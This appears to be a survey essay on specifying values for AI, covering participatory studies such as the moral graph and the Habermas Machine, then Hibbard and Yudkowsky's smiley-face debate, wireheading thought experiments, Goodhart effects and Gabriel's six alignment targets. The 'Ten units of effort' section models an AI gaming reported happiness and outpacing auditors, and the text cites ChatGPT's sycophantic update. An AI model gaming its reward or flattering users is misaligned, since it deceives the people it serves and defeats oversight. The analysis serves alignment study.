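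GPT-4 interviewed participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what they had paid attention to when making difficult choices in their own life. It tried to leave out anything that mattered only as a means to something else, to get close to an intrinsic desire. It then summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could correct. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a card.

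One woman first said that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When the interviewer asked about her own life, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant and been scared, and that reading the Bible now helped her make decisions. GPT-4 wrote on a card titled "Religious Adherence" that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

This card sounds like something a Muslim or a Buddhist could also accept, but the woman rejected that reading because, she said, encouraging people to follow another religion would violate her own faith. When the interviewer asked again, she accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", a condition the card did not include. Here, at least, some of the apparent common ground came from the card leaving out what she disagreed with.

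### Which value is wiser?

Klingefjord and colleagues did not want to pick the most popular values, because people may learn from experience that some values are better than others. In a particular context, they called one value wiser than another if a person who had learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second. The wiser value might clarify what had mattered about the other, or balance the other against something else that mattered.

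To collect judgements about which values are wiser, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about people whose values changed. In one, a parent who wants to instil discipline comes to think that curiosity is a better way to help a child achieve something. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the second. This produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links.

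The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method first developed to rank web pages. A value ranks highly if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values, so a few links from those values can count for more than many links from lower-ranked ones. In the abortion case, the researchers looked at "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by people who said they had considered or had an abortion. As more people took part, its PageRank position improved, although it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. This is only one example, though, and someone who opposes abortion might choose different experts.

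Klingefjord and colleagues report that values converged across the political spectrum, even on abortion, but their evidence is indirect. They had a language model rate how ideological each person's first answer was, and found that people with more ideological answers felt no less well represented by the values they submitted and voted for. This suggests that committed partisans did not feel cheated, but it does not show that Democrats and Republicans judged the same values to be wiser.

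The study's main figure for agreement is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes it in two ways. In one place, it reports that 89 per cent of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. In another, it reports that, among participants whose value others had judged less wise, 89 per cent endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. The second claim is much stronger, because participants could accept their value's position as fair and still prefer it to the one judged wiser.

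For comparison, the researchers also ran two Polis votes with 300 Americans each. People who had been interviewed were more positive about the process than the Polis voters, and about 75 per cent of those interviewed said they had gained respect for the others. This respect may make a decision easier to accept, even if people still disagree about what the girl should do.

### Writing a statement together

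Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) studied political disagreement in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. In their experiments, 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants communicated only through an AI mediator, which the researchers named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions.

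The procedure for each question took about 15 minutes.

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used a voting rule to select the best candidates.
3. The members ranked these candidates, and the system sent the winner back to them for private criticism.
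4. The system wrote revised statements that took the criticism into account. The members ranked these too, and then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers set up 75 groups of six and had one person in each write the group's statement. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The AI's statements were longer, about 126 words to 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length. The mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the AI could revise their statements in this comparison, so a skilled mediator with more time might have done better.

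In three further sets of groups, with a total of 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it. In a test of this possibility, another 245 people all wrote criticisms, then compared revisions that used the criticisms with revisions that ignored them. They ranked the revisions that used the criticisms higher, so the criticisms seem to have improved the statements.

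People can agree on a statement without changing their minds about the question. The researchers asked participants for their positions before and after the discussions, and calculated the gap between the percentages on each side. If three members of a group want to lower the voting age and two don't, the gap is 60 − 40 = 20 points. If one opponent changes sides, it rises to 80 − 20 = 60. The gap grew, meaning groups were less divided, after they used the AI mediator, but not after they only exchanged opinions. Tessler and colleagues found the same pattern in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of UK residents.

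### Other explanations for the agreement

Vague wording explains part of the agreement on chatbot rules. Several principles in the Public constitution give almost no guidance, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Others conflict when applied. One calls for information that reflects all sides of a situation, and another for the answer most grounded in facts. A person who believes the moon landing was faked could vote for both and still dislike the Public model's answer about the landing. Huang and colleagues left the model to decide between conflicting principles. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that two people who both invoke "fairness" may judge it by different criteria.

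A trial with community groups had a similar problem. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes how participants from 30 organisations spent two years helping to improve a model that generates images of public spaces. They proposed 634 ideas, combined them into six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity, and then made 37,710 comparisons between images. They preferred the retrained model's images more often than the original's, but they still frequently had no preference. Mushkani argues that having no preference may express uncertainty, a balanced trade-off or a disagreement that an image cannot settle. For example, two people who agree that public spaces should be "safe" might disagree about a security camera, which could make a square feel safe to one and hostile to the other.

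Vagueness explains less of the movement toward agreement in the British groups. A panel of 155 outside raters judged the AI's statements clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators. The researchers also measured people's positions with specific claims, such as that taxes are too high, so a vaguely worded group statement could not by itself have brought those positions closer together.

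The choice of participants affects how much agreement a trial finds more than it affects whether people change their minds. Huang and colleagues recruited only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because others had given too many nonsensical answers in pilot tests. People who had never heard of chatbots might want different rules. Tessler and colleagues found most of their participants on a website for paid online tasks, but they repeated the result with a representative sample, which makes it less likely that they had recruited unusually agreeable people. They also removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, which may have excluded some of the most bitter disputes.

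The mediator's influence is harder to rule out. In the moral graph study, GPT-4 asked the questions, wrote the cards and wrote stories designed to make a character's change of values look like progress. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story may have swayed participants. They could test this by giving other participants equally persuasive stories with the change reversed. If most people still said the character had become wiser, the judgements would mainly reflect the storytelling.

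Tessler and colleagues concluded that biases in their AI did not account for the changes in people's views. Some people may instead have moved towards the majority to fit in, since support for the majority's position grew during the discussions and members could infer from the group statements roughly what the others thought. The revised statements gave prominence to the minority's criticisms, which counts against this explanation, but the outside raters found no significant difference between the AI and the human mediators in whether their statements included the minority's view. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* says that researchers have done relatively little to test whether such tools work, so it is uncertain how well the result would hold with other mediators and in other countries.

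### Changes to AI products

Public input has changed at least one widely used AI system. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that the company added a principle from the public's list to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, announced in March 2024. The principle is that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, and Anthropic says adding it reduced the model's bias. Most of the other principles were the same as those the company had published in 2023.

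*Anthropic unveils new constitution for Claude emphasizing understanding over rule following* reports that Anthropic has since moved from its 2023 constitution, a list of principles, to one that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. A principle the public added to the old list would carry over only if the company wrote it into the new document.

OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and published the results in August 2025. It compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it wants from its models, and found that the two largely agreed. It revised the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements.

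In each case, the company decided which suggestions to adopt. Mushkani distinguishes between supplying a system with data and having the standing to contest or revise decisions about it. Voters in the American trial read that the researchers would use the rules to "directly instruct" a chatbot, and the experimental model did use all 75 principles. But Anthropic chose which of those principles to put into Claude 3.

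## What happens when one element becomes a machine's goal

The principles Americans chose for a chatbot sometimes conflicted, and the researchers left the model to decide between them. A single measurable goal seems to avoid this problem, because the system only has to find the plan with the highest score.

### Happy people or smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed human happiness as the goal for machines far more intelligent than people. He wanted to give them an emotion, which he called love, instead of constraining them with laws. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more intelligent machines, which would receive a positive reward when people were happy and a negative one when they were unhappy. The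 more intelligent machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness.

Yudkowsky objected in a 2003 message that a machine could satisfy this goal with vast numbers of tiny mannequins, and Hibbard (2003) replied. In a later version of the objection, the machine fills the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

He reasons that people train the machine on smiling and frowning faces but never show it a molecular smiley face, because nobody can make one yet, so it never learns that such a thing doesn't count. While the machine is weak, it can only get more smiles by making people happy, so the design appears to work. Once it can make smiles out of molecules, it is too late to correct the machine. Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard in an email that people's frantic frowns would then count for little against so many artificial smiles.

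He compared this to a much-repeated story about the US Army, which trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs of a forest. The network did well on photographs from the original set that it had not been trained on, but failed on a new set. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

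Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using that kind of network. He also argued that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, so molecular pictures would not fool it. Yudkowsky replied that the problem affects this whole way of training machines. He argued that because the machine is its program, it would not review that program and return it for correction if it was wrong.

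Hibbard is surely right that a machine able to rearrange molecules would be able to tell a picture from a person. But its reward might not depend on the difference, just as a student can know he hasn't understood a book and still be satisfied with a good mark. Whether this ability affects what the machine pursues depends on how its designers connect the two.

In 2004 Hibbard suggested that the machine should keep relearning what happiness looks like and who counts as human, and that the people it currently recognised should tell it whether it was right. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, and the new design seems open to the same objection. A machine that learns from signs of agreement could fake those too, for example by playing recordings of approving voices, so relearning helps only as long as real people can still correct the machine.

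*The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) also changed the machine's goal, from immediate pleasure to long-term life satisfaction, with priority given to the least happy people. When a critic said that the machine could switch on people's pleasure centres and leave them on, Hibbard (2006) answered that drug-induced ecstasy is not the only form of happiness.

He himself noticed that the machine might also kill people it could not console. To prevent this, he suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy. But no plan could make the dead happier, so they would always be among the least happy and every plan would score the same. Designers could break the tie by comparing the next least happy person, but only if they noticed the problem. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged a mistake in the original article.

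### Changing people instead of their lives

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagined a machine with almost unlimited power that follows its instructions exactly. They compared it to a golem, a creature from Jewish folklore that might polish a dish until it was as thin as paper. They then gave the machine several definitions of what people want.

Suppose a machine's designers define its goal as pleasure in the human brain. According to research that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is something that brain areas called hedonic hotspots add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. The machine could use drugs or surgery to add as much pleasure as possible to everything people feel. It could also choose one experience that is easy to provide, such as lying motionless on the ground, and make that blissful. This would resemble Nozick's experience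 machine, except that nobody would have agreed to enter it.

The designers might define pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal in a brain or a computer. The machine would then not need people to produce pleasure. It could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each with its reward signal set to the highest possible value.

A machine with the goal of satisfying desires could change either the world or the desires themselves, although this goal seems more respectful because it leaves people to decide what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why changing the desires might be easier. One person's preferences may be inconsistent, as in Allais's two choices, so that no world could satisfy them all. Different people's preferences also conflict. If the farmer wants rain on the day that the bride wants sunshine, the machine could rewire both to want nothing except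 to lie on the ground. Requiring that desires be satisfied in fact, and not just in someone's imagination, would not prevent this, because both would really be getting what they wanted.

A machine that aimed to reduce suffering would be no safer, since it could end all human suffering by painlessly killing everyone. If designers forbade it to alter people's brains, they would have to define which changes are acceptable, because learning French and drinking coffee both alter the brain. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a rule against harm has the same difficulty.

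A better reply is that the machine should serve the desires people have now. Hardly anyone wants an operation that would make them love lying on the ground, so the machine would not perform it. People also have desires about their own desires. In one of Muehlhauser and Helm's examples, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. The machine could help her lose the craving without assuming she would welcome any other change.

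But a machine built this way would make present desires permanent. One built in 1700 might still be serving the wishes of slave owners. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore prefer approaches like coherent extrapolated volition, which would let values develop. They leave open which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to include and how far those values would converge.

Their cases are thought experiments, and they do not claim to have shown that every moral theory would fail. Their conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that the machine is extremely powerful and follows its goal literally. A weaker system could not rewire anyone's brain, but changing how people answer a question might still be easier for it than changing their lives.

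### Ten units of effort

Suppose a company tells an AI system to raise the happiness its users report, and the system has 10 units of effort to spend. Each unit spent improving users' lives, such as by finding them jobs or arranging visits to friends, adds 1 point of reported happiness. Each unit spent altering the reports adds 3 points, which the system could do by wording the questions more cheerfully or asking them just after users have had good news.

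If the system spends *x* units on better lives and the rest on altering reports, its score is

x + 3(10 − x) = 30 − 2x.

The score is highest, at 30, when *x* is 0, and the system then improves no lives. If it had spent everything on better lives, it would have scored only 10.

The system would still spend all its effort on altering reports if each unit of effort spent on them added 1.1 points instead of 3. The split is less extreme if improving lives brings diminishing returns. If reports add 3 points per unit, but the first unit spent on lives adds 5, the second adds 4, and each later unit adds 2 or less, the system would spend two units on lives and eight on reports. It would score 33 points, only 9 of them from real improvements.

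Testing might not reveal the problem. Until the system discovered how to alter reports, it would put all its effort into improving people's lives, and the rising scores would seem to prove that the goal was good. *What Do You Think About Machines That Think? (2015)*, a collection published by Edge, includes a similar story about an AI that at first makes people smile, so the method seems to pass its test.

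Auditors could help by finding and cancelling altered reports. If they catch a proportion *p* of the false points, each unit spent on altering reports adds only 3(1 − *p*) points, which is less than 1 when *p* is more than two-thirds. But if the system gets better at altering reports and can add 10 false points per unit, the auditors have to catch more than 90 per cent of them to keep the gain below 1.

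These numbers are invented, and real systems may have few ways to alter reports. The sycophantic update to ChatGPT was a mild case of the same problem, if OpenAI is right that the model had learned to please users at the expense of good advice. The argument also applies whatever people ultimately want. Even if everyone wanted only happiness, as psychological hedonism claims, reported happiness would still be a proxy for it.

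### Leaving out one value

Yudkowsky denies that a nearly correct goal will lead to a nearly perfect result, because he thinks that losing even one value could make the future worthless. If a machine's goal left out people's dislike of boredom, for example, they might spend eternity "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again." His other examples are a future without contact with reality and one without consciousness.

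Whether losing one value would be disastrous depends partly on how values combine. Suppose a future scores 10 out of 10 for each of pleasure, variety and contact with reality. Losing all the variety would reduce the future's worth from 30 to 20 if the scores are added, but from 1,000 to 0 if they are multiplied. Yudkowsky thinks at least some values combine in the second way. Consciousness is a plausible example, because pleasure is impossible without it. Variety is a less clear one, because many people would think a repetitive but pleasant life is worth something.

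In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues more generally that two measures can agree in ordinary circumstances but diverge when someone searches very hard for the highest score on one of them. For example, people who walk 8,000 steps a day tend to be healthier than people who walk 2,000, so a step counter is a reasonable guide to health. But the highest step counts would come from strapping the counter to a machine, and they wouldn't reflect anybody's health. Researchers call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target.

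Carlsmith does not think this argument proves that value is fragile, because it would still need to explain when and why the two measures diverge. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole value, which is only one kind of error. A goal that gives variety slightly too little weight might lead to a much better future than one that omits it.

The argument also seems to prove too much, because people's values differ too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss. Utilitarians who want to maximise happiness and those who want only to minimise suffering agree about many everyday choices, but with unlimited power the first group would seek as much bliss as possible and the second might prefer that nobody existed. If small differences in values were always disastrous, almost anyone's values would be disastrous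 by everyone else's standards. But Carlsmith thinks many people would create a future far better than a worthless one, and that this might show how similar an AI's values need to be to ours.

The danger is also greater if one system pursues its goal without limit. Some researchers have therefore designed systems called quantilizers, which, as Gabriel describes them, may be indifferent between the options in a top tier of good outcomes. Whether this helps depends on where the tier begins. In the effort example, if the tier began at a score of 10, the system could put all its effort into better lives, but its goal would not favor that option. If the tier began at 25, the system would have to spend at least eight of its ten units on altering reports, assuming it works in whole units.

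### Six possible targets

Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. He defines interests as what is objectively good for the person, and values as what she or her society thinks the system morally ought to do. His objections can help to judge each target by the four tests for a specification.

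| Target | Does it decide between plans? | Can people measure it? | Can they compare it between individuals? | Is it safe to pursue hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Only if someone has given one | Yes | No | No |
| Expressed intentions | Often | Partly | No | Only if the intention is good |
| Revealed preferences | In familiar situations | Partly | No | No |
| Informed preferences | If there is one informed answer | Not directly | No | Unclear |
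| Interests | Until they conflict | Partly | Roughly | Depends on the measure |
| Values | If someone has ranked them | Partly | Only by an agreed rule | Depends on the values |

Literal instructions fail most obviously. Gabriel describes an AI trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles, scoring points, and never finished the race. A system that acted on its designers' intentions would have raced. But intentions can also fail as a goal, because people sometimes intend harm, and a system that acts quickly may face decisions that nobody has formed an intention about.

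A system that followed revealed preferences could act without waiting for instructions, but people's choices show little about situations they have rarely faced, such as emergencies. People also adapt to hardship. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had few opportunities and little hope may come to accept deprivation more easily than others do. If a woman has stopped applying for better jobs because she expects rejection, a system that followed her choices would stop showing her those jobs. A system that followed informed preferences would correct for her mistake about her chances, but it would not restrain a man who knew all the facts and still wanted to hurt someone.

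Interests are easier to compare between people. Even people who disagree about the good life can usually see that a starving man needs food more than his neighbour needs a second helping. Gabriel thinks disagreement about the main parts of well-being, such as health, shelter, education and relationships, is fairly narrow. But a system that served only interests might do wrong, for example by helping to convict an innocent man if that would prevent a riot and so serve the interests of most of the town.

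Gabriel prefers values because they can combine the other targets. A system could follow a person's intentions within limits that protect other people, and also consider animals and future generations. This makes values the most complete of the six targets, but they also leave the most undecided, because someone has to choose the limits and decide which takes priority when they conflict.

He also warns that engineers' methods may favour some values over others. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, which resembles the utilitarian aim of maximising total happiness. It is less clear how reinforcement learning could guarantee a right, such as the innocent man's right not to be convicted, which applies no matter how much others would gain.

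### What researchers mean by "values"

Smart and colleagues found that most alignment researchers do not specify which target they mean. They began with four influential papers, all closely related to learning from human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. From these they chose 94 that focused on values, favouring the most cited. Of the 94, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a substitute for them, 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation, and 91 per cent did not identify whose values they meant.

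These percentages may not apply to alignment research as a whole, because papers that cite work on learning from human preferences are especially likely to use preferences and to maximise a score. Smart and colleagues say the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising. The lack of definitions is harder to explain this way, because researchers who use preferences can still say what they think preferences represent.

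Two coders read each paper. They agreed only 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper was monist, pluralist or neither, with a kappa of about 0.22, and 51 per cent of the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. Smart and colleagues put the overall agreement at around 85 per cent, but the figures they list for 15 questions average about 70 per cent.

The papers may have been too vague to classify, but the definitions may also have caused some of the disagreement. Smart and colleagues defined monism as the view that value has a single dimension, and pluralism as the view that it has several irreducible ones. These definitions don't distinguish between valuing only one thing and measuring several things on one scale. A paper that combines helpfulness and harmlessness into one reward names two values but measures them on one scale, so one coder could reasonably call it pluralist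 and another monist.

Researchers who use a single reward are committed to a common scale, which is already a strong assumption. Smart and colleagues go too far when they also claim that anyone who trains models by optimising preferences is committed to monism. Leila's utilities put company, music and quiet on one scale without implying that she wanted all three for the sake of something else.

### Giving the machine a narrower job

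Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. Designers would then stop looking for one goal that represents everything a person wants. People already hold human professionals to standards for their roles. An accountant, for example, has to keep accurate records and refuse to falsify her client's tax return, but she doesn't need a theory of what makes his life go well.

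An assistant that worked like this could arrange the overworked mother's calendar, point out that her plan leaves only five hours a night for sleep, and ask before cancelling anything. It would not have to decide whether she ultimately wants pleasure, achievement or her father's company. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still allow a single reward for a narrow task where people are willing to weigh different considerations on one scale, such as time and fuel when planning a route.

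Standards of this kind are also less likely than a score to push a system to extremes. Once an accountant's records are accurate, she has no reason to keep making them more accurate at the expense of everything else. But people still have to agree on the standards. They disagree about how human a chatbot should seem, and there is no long-established profession on which to model an AI companion. A general-purpose assistant may act as a tutor in one conversation and a legal adviser in the next, so "be a good assistant" could be almost as vague as "do what is good".

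Someone can also accept that everyone ultimately wants happiness but deny that a machine should pursue it for them. A friend may hope you enjoy your birthday without monitoring your mood all day and trying to correct it. On this view, each person pursues her own happiness, and the machine helps with what she asks and avoids hurting her or anyone else. This would remove the machine's reason to alter people's brains or their reports of happiness. But the machine would still need a way to judge what counts as help, which leads back to intentions and limits on them. The main advantage of this view is that the person decides whether the help has made her happier.

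### A goal with many parts

A system that only did what people asked might never help them live better. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that most alignment research tries to steer systems away from harm without giving them anything good to aim at. Its authors, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to support flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships as well as satisfaction with life.

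Laukkonen and colleagues reject treating well-being as one quantity to maximise, and they want people and communities to decide for themselves what flourishing involves. If a man asked his assistant to remind him in the evenings that he is trying to drink less, they would accept this because he has authorised the system to hold him to one of his own goals. They would object if a company decided that all its users should drink less and quietly steered them towards it. They would also let people choose a system that only follows instructions.

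Ruan and colleagues propose measures of flourishing that range from physical to planetary well-being. They would judge an AI system by how much better people's lives are than they would have been without it, weighed against its costs and risks. Suppose employees' stress falls by 5 points after their company introduces an AI scheduler, but falls by 4 points in similar offices without one. The company should then credit the scheduler with only 1 point of the reduction.

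A goal with several parts protects against leaving out a value. It protects less against altered reports, because a system that can make people report more happiness might also make them report better friendships. Ruan and colleagues therefore combine reports with other evidence, such as administrative records. Faking both happier reports and a fall in hospital admissions is harder than faking the reports alone, though a system could reduce admissions by discouraging sick people from going to hospital.

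It matters whether people use such measures to judge a system or to train it. A yearly survey may work well as a check as long as the system is not trained to raise the results. Ruan and colleagues are not entirely consistent on this point. They want flourishing to become "a governing objective function" for AI, but warn against using their own measure as a reward function yet.

### Learning values without defining them

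Perhaps nobody has to define happiness or flourishing for an AI system, because it can learn what people value from their writing. Language models can already explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person, although no programmer defined happiness for them. This supports Hibbard's prediction that machines would become good at recognising what people mean. It also weakens any argument that assumes a powerful machine would understand its goal only literally.

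Learning from text can teach a model about human values, but it does less to settle what the model would pursue. Developers usually train the model further to get high scores from a reward model or to follow written principles. GPT-4o could presumably have explained what honest advice is, but it still flattered people after the 2025 update. A model's knowledge of human values is useful only if its training makes that knowledge guide its behaviour.

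People's writing is also an imperfect record of what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, then asked him to explain his choice. Very few men noticed the switch. Some said they liked the woman's smile, though the woman they had chosen looked solemn. If people invent reasons so easily, a model trained on their explanations will learn some false ones. Gabriel adds that even a perfect record of people's beliefs would not show whether those beliefs are right, and that someone has to decide whose behaviour a model should learn from.

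*The Specification Trap* argues that anything a model learns about values will also go out of date, partly because AI changes the world in which people formed those values. Suppose developers train an assistant to get a user's consent before doing anything important. At first, her consent means that she has considered the plan. After a year of friendly conversations, she may trust the assistant so much that she approves plans she would once have refused. The assistant still has her consent, but that consent no longer protects her as it did. *The Specification Trap* recommends continually revising the values through contact with the people they affect, but people who trust the assistant too much may see nothing to revise.

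Developers train models on text and also guide them with written principles, but neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution gives a model a quantity of happiness to maximise. Laukkonen and colleagues think that written principles could teach models to support well-being, but that developers so far use them mainly to prevent harm.

Written principles can also include several values without putting them on one scale, but the model still has to apply them. *The Specification Trap* points out that telling a model to be helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it. If a bride asks for a strict diet to fit into her dress in two weeks, the most helpful answer by her standards may be bad for her health. Smart and colleagues add that outsiders may trust a written specification too readily. They report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access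 to its archives because of the company's claims about its constitution, although nobody had independently evaluated the method.
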